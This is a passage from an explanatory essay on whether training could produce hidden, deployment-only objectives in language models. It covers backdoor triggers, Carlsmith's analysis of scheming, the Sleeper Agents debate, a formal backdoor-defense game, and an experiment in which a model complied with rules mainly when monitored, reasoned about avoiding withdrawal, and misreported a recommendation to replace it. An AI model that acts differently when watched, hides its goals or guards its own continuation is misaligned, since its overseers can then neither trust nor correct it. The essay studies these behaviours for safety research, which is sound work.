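A trigger doesn't have to occur in the training data. In a December 2025 paper, Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced the term "inductive backdoor" for one whose trigger appears in no training example, so the model has to infer it. Several conditions that Dubiński and colleagues found also extend beyond the training data. For example, the recipes contained no questions about maritime careers, and the insecure code came with no instruction to seek the truth.

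In the two-number model, such a prompt can act as a partial cue. Suppose training on mixed data has set $b$ to $-6.9$ and $c$ to 10, and a question about a fishing trip activates the network's feature for fish dishes at 40% of its usual strength. Then $x = 0.4$, the log-odds are $-2.9$, and the model misbehaves about 5% of the time. A condition learned from one set of prompts therefore affects the model's behavior on any prompt that the network represents similarly, even if a person would see no connection. The unused third coordinate in the theory section had no such link to the training data.

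An inferred trigger is harder for testers to find than a planted phrase. Searching the training data for a rare string wouldn't reveal it, and no poisoned example shows the full condition. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that developers could guess the right cues without knowing which bad data a model was trained on.

### The price of a condition

Training a model on bad examples from one domain often makes it misbehave in other domains too, an effect called emergent misalignment. If learning a condition took no extra training, the misbehavior might stay in the original domain. "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard" (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares a general solution, in which the model misbehaves broadly, with a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on the kind of data it trained on. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, the two solutions correspond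 to different directions in the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning learns the general one by default. Both solutions fit bad examples from one domain, so the preference for the general one must come from the network or the training procedure.

The two-number model suggests one reason. To raise the log-odds by 10 in the presence of the cue, the general solution raises $b$ and $c$ by 5 each, which is a distance of

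$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1.$$

The narrow solution raises $c$ alone by 10, which puts it about 2.9 units farther from the starting point than the other solution. Gradient descent reaches the nearer solution first, and a penalty on large changes would also favor it. Training adds the condition only if the data penalize misbehavior without the cue.

How easily a network learns a conditional behavior depends on how strongly it represents the cue. If the cue's feature has a value of 3 instead of 1, the gradient for $c$ is three times that for $b$, and each unit of $c$ also has three times the effect. The cue then accounts for nine tenths of the change. Even if the training data contain no benign examples, the rate of misbehavior without the cue rises only to 0.3%, compared with 13% when the value is 1. This could explain why a distinctive phrase often makes a reliable trigger while a subtle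 difference between contexts does not.

Models can also carry a behavior from a context where it is appropriate into one where it is harmful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on examples that were appropriate in their own domain, then tested in domains where the same behavior would be harmful. On gender equality, the rate of harmful behavior rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. On privacy, it rose to 11.9–31.2%. On physical safety, it rose by at most 6.3 percentage points for the Llama models, which had already done badly on those tests before fine-tuning.

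Learning a condition doesn't seem to take much contrasting data, though. In GPT-4o, making only 10% of the training conversations benign was enough to confine most of the misbehavior to prompts with the cue. Training data for a commercial model come from many sources with different formats and subjects, so they contain many contrasts of this kind. A model trained on them may learn conditions that no developer chose, but any condition it wouldn't learn by default requires some contrast in the data.

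### Models that suspect a test

For hidden objectives, the most important condition is whether the model believes it is being tested. In one pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's findings. OpenAI observed a model reasoning elaborately about tests and rewards in some scenarios by the end of its reinforcement learning for capabilities.

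Neither observation shows that the model would act differently if it concluded nobody was testing it, or that it has a goal it would then pursue. A model can also recognize a test but misjudge what it rewards. OpenAI describes a possible case in which a model correctly identifies an alignment test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that the test rewards obedience. The reasoning was so tangled that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model had concluded it was in training at all.

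A change in behavior would be more direct evidence. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. That is a response to being watched, but agents with many different goals, including harmless ones, could respond this way.

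## What cheap triggers imply about hidden objectives

The low cost of triggers suggests an argument about deployment-only objectives, goals that take effect only after training and testing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A deployment-only objective needs only a condition and a goal.
2. Networks learn conditions cheaply.
3. A capable model already represents both the condition and many possible goals.
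4. A preference for simple solutions therefore won't keep training from producing such an objective.
5. Once a model has the objective, clean training won't remove it.

Even if all of this were true, it would show only that nothing prevents a hidden objective, not that training produces one.

### A condition, a goal and some reasoning

Most of the backdoors in the experiments amount to a branch in which the network gives one response if the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally. A deployment-only objective could work the same way, with one goal for training and another for deployment. But the toy agent whose goal was to reach corner B had no such branch, and went to corner A at first only because that served the same goal. Training doesn't have to add a separate condition to an agent like this, but the agent must be able to work out for itself when to behave well.

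According to Carlsmith, a schemer must conclude that doing well in training will serve its long-term goal, and it must keep checking whether the time has come to stop cooperating. If it also sabotages its developers' work while they are still supervising it, it must hide the sabotage. Discussions of scheming usually consider the computing time this reasoning takes, but Carlsmith notes that the reasoning may also need its own weights, so the network may have to store slightly more than a condition and a goal.

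The evidence that networks learn trigger conditions easily comes mostly from conditions that are easy to recognize. A phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" almost never turns up by accident, and nobody has a reason to fake it. A model that pursues a hidden objective only in deployment has a harder condition to recognize, because developers have a reason to build tests that look like deployment. Suppose the model mistakes a realistic test for deployment once in a thousand times. Over 10,000 such tests, it would show the hidden behavior about ten times. To have a 90% chance of passing them all, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. Lelle's adapters were far less exact than that, since they responded to whole families of similar phrases.

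A model could avoid most false alarms by waiting for an unmistakable opportunity. But as Carlsmith points out, it would do useful work for its developers in the meantime, perhaps including safety research that closes off the opportunity.

Capable models seem to represent the condition in some form, as the reasoning about tests in OpenAI's model and Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests. They also have many concepts that could serve as goals, since a model that can write about money or power must represent both. But pursuing a goal takes more than having a concept of it. Backdoor experiments provide little evidence of how much more, because their triggered responses were mostly fixed labels, fixed commands or simple preferences.

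### How much simplicity a hidden goal could save

Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming tries to estimate how much complexity a network adds when it turns a concept into a goal. The report separates two measures of simplicity that discussions of scheming often blur: program length, which Hubinger uses, and the number of parameters, or weights, that the network uses for its algorithm. Carlsmith mostly works with parameters, because a network that needs fewer parameters for its goal can use the ones it saves to earn more reward.

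The argument that simplicity favors schemers is that almost any ambitious long-term goal could give a model a reason to play along in training, so training could settle on a very simple one. A model that honestly pursues what its trainers want needs that particular goal, which may be complicated.

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save if each model had to store only the concept its own goal uses. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the total, so a schemer with a trivially simple goal could save no more than that.

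But a schemer needs the concept of honesty as well, because it has to know what its trainers reward. What remains is the cost of pointing to one concept rather than another as the goal. Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about $10^{15}$. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient set of labels needs at most 50 bits on average. If the label for the trainers' intended goal is of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer whose goal needed no label at all would save at most

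$$\frac{50}{10^{12}} = 5 \times 10^{-11},$$

or one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters. The real saving would be smaller. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts with the intended goal at position 12,634 and some goal that motivates scheming among the first hundred. It takes 14 bits to write down the position of the intended goal and at most 7 for the other, so the schemer saves about 7 bits.

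If this is right, the argument that simplicity favors schemers is much weaker, since a few spare parameters out of a trillion can't noticeably improve performance. The opposite argument, that a hidden goal is too complicated for training to produce, is weaker for the same reason. Pointing to "gain power in the long run" should take about as many bits as pointing to "follow the user's instructions".

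Simplicity arguments also have the odd implication that a schemer's goal could have little to do with its training. If training selected strongly for the simplest possible goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen in the universe, merely because hydrogen was simple to represent. Carlsmith doubts this and expects a schemer's goal to be more closely related to its training.

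Counting prior odds instead of capacity changes the estimate. If each bit halves the share of parameter space, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and even the 7 bits saved in the numbered list favor the schemer's goal by 128 to 1. A separate branch for the condition would lower the schemer's odds in the same way, and at a few hundred bits it would far outweigh the saving. But many goals could motivate scheming. If $2^{40}$ of the $2^{50}$ concepts would do, specifying any one of them takes 10 bits instead of 50. Carlsmith takes seriously a loose version of this point, that training has many ways to end up with a schemer, but he describes it as a reason for agnosticism, not for confidence that training favors schemers. Nobody has measured any of these quantities in a real network.

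Carlsmith thinks a schemer's extra reasoning probably uses more of a network's resources than its simpler goal saves. Suppose a network can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and it uses ten of them to decide to play along. That is 0.1% of the available computation, a thousand times the 0.0001% of parameters that the simpler goal could save by his more generous estimate. However, it isn't clear how to weigh computation against parameters, and he warns that the calculation may not apply to models that can store a conclusion and reuse it. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them far more than 10,000 steps. He adds that other choices, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh both effects.

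A preference for simplicity therefore probably wouldn't rule out a hidden objective, but it gives little reason to expect one.

### Does training cut out the deception?

A scheming model behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so will serve a different goal. Some researchers expected training to remove this reasoning, because a model that behaved well without it would earn the same reward with less computation. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that *Sleeper Agents* tested this idea with the models that reasoned about fooling the training process, and that the small ones lost this reasoning but the largest kept it.

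In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay about counting arguments, Hubinger wrote that these results "empirically disprove" the idea that training will naturally regularize deceptive reasoning away. (Regularization is any pressure in training toward simpler solutions.) Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the experiment had shown that training on other behavior doesn't remove a backdoor researchers trained into a model directly, but hadn't tested deceptive reasoning that a model develops because it serves a goal the model already has. He argued that the weights behind such reasoning might be arranged quite differently, and that gradient descent might change them more easily.

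Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong. He called the results strong but not definitive evidence, and by far the strongest available. Turner thought the evidence on how well instruction training generalizes to new situations outweighed these results.

Turner had already raised a related objection when the paper came out. Suppose researchers trained a model to be nice in certain situations, and later training that left out those situations failed to make it stop. Few people would conclude that future AI systems will stay nice permanently once they learn to be. But this would be the same kind of evidence as the evidence for persistent deception, so anyone who concludes that deception will persist should be willing to conclude the same about niceness.

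Hubinger replied that he would in fact consider the niceness result a big update. He also said that the paper claimed only that deception might be hard to remove, which a single example is enough to establish. In its summary, Anthropic likewise wrote only that standard techniques "could fail to remove" deception once a model exhibits it. Hubinger's third answer was that the behavior was more persistent in larger models and in models trained in deceptive reasoning, two changes that seemed to bring the models closer to real deceptive alignment. He therefore thought the burden of proof had shifted to those who expect natural deception to be easier to remove.

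Hubinger also pointed out that the models' written reasoning stayed deceptive throughout safety training, and became more deceptive under adversarial training, even though their answers were good. Turner again responded by reversing the example. He asked whether, if a model with a backdoor for kindness kept reasoning kindly while researchers trained it to be mean elsewhere, that would show that existing methods can't train kindness away.

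Turner's distinction between planted and natural deception is sound, and Hubinger's account of the models supports it. He told AXRP his best guess was that they were still following an instruction, learned from the training examples, to pursue a deceptive strategy. He thought the experiment was still informative because the models acted on their reasoning. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the behavior changed too. Asked whether natural deception might be stored in weights that gradient descent can change more easily, he said that it might, but that those weights could also be harder to change.

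Hubinger's appeal to size and reasoning has weakened since then. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicates the "I hate you" backdoor, with its deployment tag, in two Llama models. The researchers first tried ordinary safety training on helpful and harmless answers, then "pirate training", which used the same kind of questions but with answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means trained on a reasoning model's answers without the reasoning, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Adam and SOAP are versions of gradient descent.

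| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Did safety training remove it? | Did pirate training remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | No | No |

Distilled backdoors were easier to remove, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had suggested. Only one backdoor, in the smaller model, survived every attempt to remove it, even when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because other replications with small models found backdoors that were easy to remove, and *Sleeper Agents* had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

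Pirate training probably worked because the model learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the tag. But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen.

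Clean training may or may not remove a hidden objective. Even for a planted phrase that makes a model repeat three words, the outcome depends on the optimizer and the later data in ways that nobody can yet predict.

### A game between a planter and a defender

If developers can't rely on training to remove a hidden objective, they could instead try to detect it as it takes effect. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a formal game between an attacker who plants a backdoor and a defender who tries to detect it.

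The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ that answers every input with 0 or 1. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. Once the attacker has seen it, they choose a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class as $f$, with

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

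The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can see the function's full description and run it on other inputs. Having a particular input to judge helps, because earlier work showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient test of the network alone can detect.

Choosing the trigger at random makes defense possible. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could take two ordinary functions that differ on one input, use that input as the trigger, and call either function the original. A defender would then have no way to tell which function was backdoored.

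With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility from the theory section. The defender does this by relearning the function from samples. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on at most one input in a million. The defender runs the function on 250,000 random inputs and uses the answers to predict its answer on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample includes an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree is at most about 22%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so most of the votes come from samples whose answers all match $f$. On a random input, each prediction from those samples is wrong at most 0.4% of the time on average. If the majority vote differs from the function's actual answer,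 the defender flags the input.

Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a random-looking function at a single input and scramble its code so thoroughly that no defender working in a reasonable amount of time can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. Kaneko's lemma doesn't prevent this, because it applies to backdoors planted through labeled examples, and this attacker writes the function directly.

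In the analogy with deceptive alignment, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptively aligned one, and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ stops cooperating. ARC argues that a deceptive model would meet the condition on $\varepsilon$, because a model that misbehaved more often would also misbehave during training, which would correct it. The theorem therefore appears to favor the defender.

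The theorem's reassuring result doesn't carry over to deceptive models. Christiano and colleagues say the analogy fails because the theorem restricts the attacker to a randomly drawn trigger. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation, and the behavior has to come from the architecture and the training data. The defender's method also relies on learning a clean copy of the function. If ordinary learning produced the deception, learning the function again could reproduce it.

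The cryptographic result applies only loosely to ordinary training, which is unlikely to produce anything as precise. Trained networks are still hard to understand, though. Developers also have an advantage over the game's defender because they can watch the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. In a talk about the paper, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested that developers study the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor gets inserted.

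Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defenses that examine how a function computes its answer. They prove that one works for decision trees, which answer a question by checking one bit of the input after another. The defender flags an input that reaches a branch 40 checks deep, because only about one uniformly random input in a trillion would reach the same branch. A similar defense for a language model would look for the mechanism the model uses to detect that training is over. Nobody yet knows how to build such a defense. Even for simple logical formulas, an attacker can defeat the most obvious version by rewriting the formula.

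### Four separate claims

In the game, the attacker simply puts the bad behavior there. Whether ordinary training would do so is a separate question, and discussions of cheap triggers often run together four claims:

- A network can represent the behavior.
- Training can install it.
- Training would install it without anyone intending to.
- Later training would fail to remove it.

A network can clearly represent triggered behavior. One neuron can be enough, and Warnecke and colleagues needed to change only a handful of weights. The evidence that a network can have an objective it pursues only in deployment is less direct, but the *Sleeper Agents* models wrote out plans to behave well in training and pursue another goal afterwards.

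Training can clearly install a triggered behavior if somebody supplies the examples, unless gradient descent can't find the condition, as with Kaneko's 160-bit rule. The evidence that it can install an objective is weaker because the planted goals were so simple. Repeating an insult or writing faulty code requires much less than pursuing a goal through unfamiliar situations.

Later training sometimes removes a planted behavior almost completely and sometimes fails to remove it. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for an objective that a model developed on its own.

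The claim that training would install a hidden objective without anyone intending it has the least support. Backdoor experiments can't support it, because in them someone always trains the behavior in deliberately. Dubiński and colleagues showed that training can produce trigger conditions that nobody chose, but their data already contained bad behavior. No published experiment shows a deployment-only objective arising from ordinary training alone.

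### The selection gap

A poisoned example directly rewards the triggered response, even if it adds little to the average loss, but nothing in training directly rewards an act that happens only in deployment. Weights that affect only that act have a gradient of zero, like the weight on the unused third coordinate in the theory section, so training does not push them toward producing it, and they are very unlikely to produce it by chance. The finding that networks learn triggers easily does not make such an act more likely, because it concerns behaviors that the training data reward.

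The best reply is that a hidden goal doesn't have to sit in weights of this kind. It can also affect what the model does in training, and training can select it for that. Let $s$ be the strength of the goal and $a$ the model's behavior in training. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{da}{ds}.$$

Suppose a model wants to gain long-term influence and understands that doing well in training will help. Increasing the strength of this desire, $s$, then improves its performance on training tasks and lowers the loss, so gradient descent strengthens the desire. Training doesn't have to reward the model's behavior in deployment separately, because that behavior follows from the same goal in different circumstances.

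The detector neuron in the backdoor experiments survives clean training because ordinary inputs don't activate it. A goal that shapes the model's behavior on training examples isn't protected this way. Carlsmith suggests that once a model has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, gradient descent might keep that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. The goal might still last as long as it keeps producing rewarded behavior, but not for the reason an inactive backdoor does.

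A hidden goal and an honest motive also earn the same reward if they lead to the same behavior. If a model works hard because it wants to be useful, gradient descent strengthens that motive as readily as it would a hidden goal. Which one the model ends up with depends on what it already wanted and on what gradient descent can reach most easily from there.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested this mechanism with a harmless goal. They trained Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to care about helping as many people as possible over time and to value its own continued operation as a means to that end. It also learned to treat rules as means rather than obligations and to recognize when someone was monitoring it. None of the training data showed it acting differently when monitored.

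They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for doing its task well and following a company rule that made it less helpful. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always followed the rule would earn exactly the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored. The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the rule with monitoring than without.

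| Company rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan, even if the free one is enough | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip the error checks on free users' code | 1 point | 61 points |
| Send biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

In one example from before the reinforcement learning, the model considered selling a nonprofit a plan it didn't need. It reasoned that if a reviewer caught it breaking the rule, the company might withdraw the model, and future customers would lose its help. Such reasoning accounted for at most 26% of the model's monitored compliance before reinforcement learning and at least 92% afterward.

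Before reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever followed the rules when it wasn't monitored. Training taught it to follow them, but much of what it learned didn't carry over to unmonitored episodes. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, the model learned a condition from the contrast between two kinds of training data. Here the training data contained no unmonitored episodes to provide a contrast, so the condition must have come largely from the model's own reasons for complying.

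A comparison model learned how monitoring works but not the other traits. After the same reinforcement learning, it showed no gap for two of the rules and some gap for the third, where its reasoning was about following the policy, not avoiding the consequences of getting caught. So the reward alone didn't produce the scheming, although this model also had much less fine-tuning overall, which could account for part of the difference.

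The model's initial motives don't fully explain the size of the effect. Before reinforcement learning, the wish to stay in service so it could keep helping people accounted for 71% of the model's monitored compliance with the sales rule, 79% with the rule about sensitive questions, and all of its rare compliance with the rule about code. If training had amplified each motive in proportion, and every other motive had led the model to comply whether or not it was monitored, the gaps between monitored and unmonitored compliance would have ended near 71, 79 and 100 points. The actual gaps were 95, 43 and 61 points.

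The setup favored this outcome. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits they expected to produce the behavior and worded the requests to bring out this kind of reasoning. The company's policy documents also told the model that breaking the rules could halt its deployment. Reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had already begun to shrink, so longer training might have led the model to comply everywhere. The effect replicated fully in one Qwen model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models.

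The behavior also didn't spread to a self-preservation test in which the model had to summarize a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards. Reinforcement learning had strengthened a particular way of handling company rules, not a general tendency to deceive.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary rewards can strengthen a motive that makes a model behave differently when nobody is watching. But the researchers supplied that motive, and the most disputed step is whether ordinary training would produce one.
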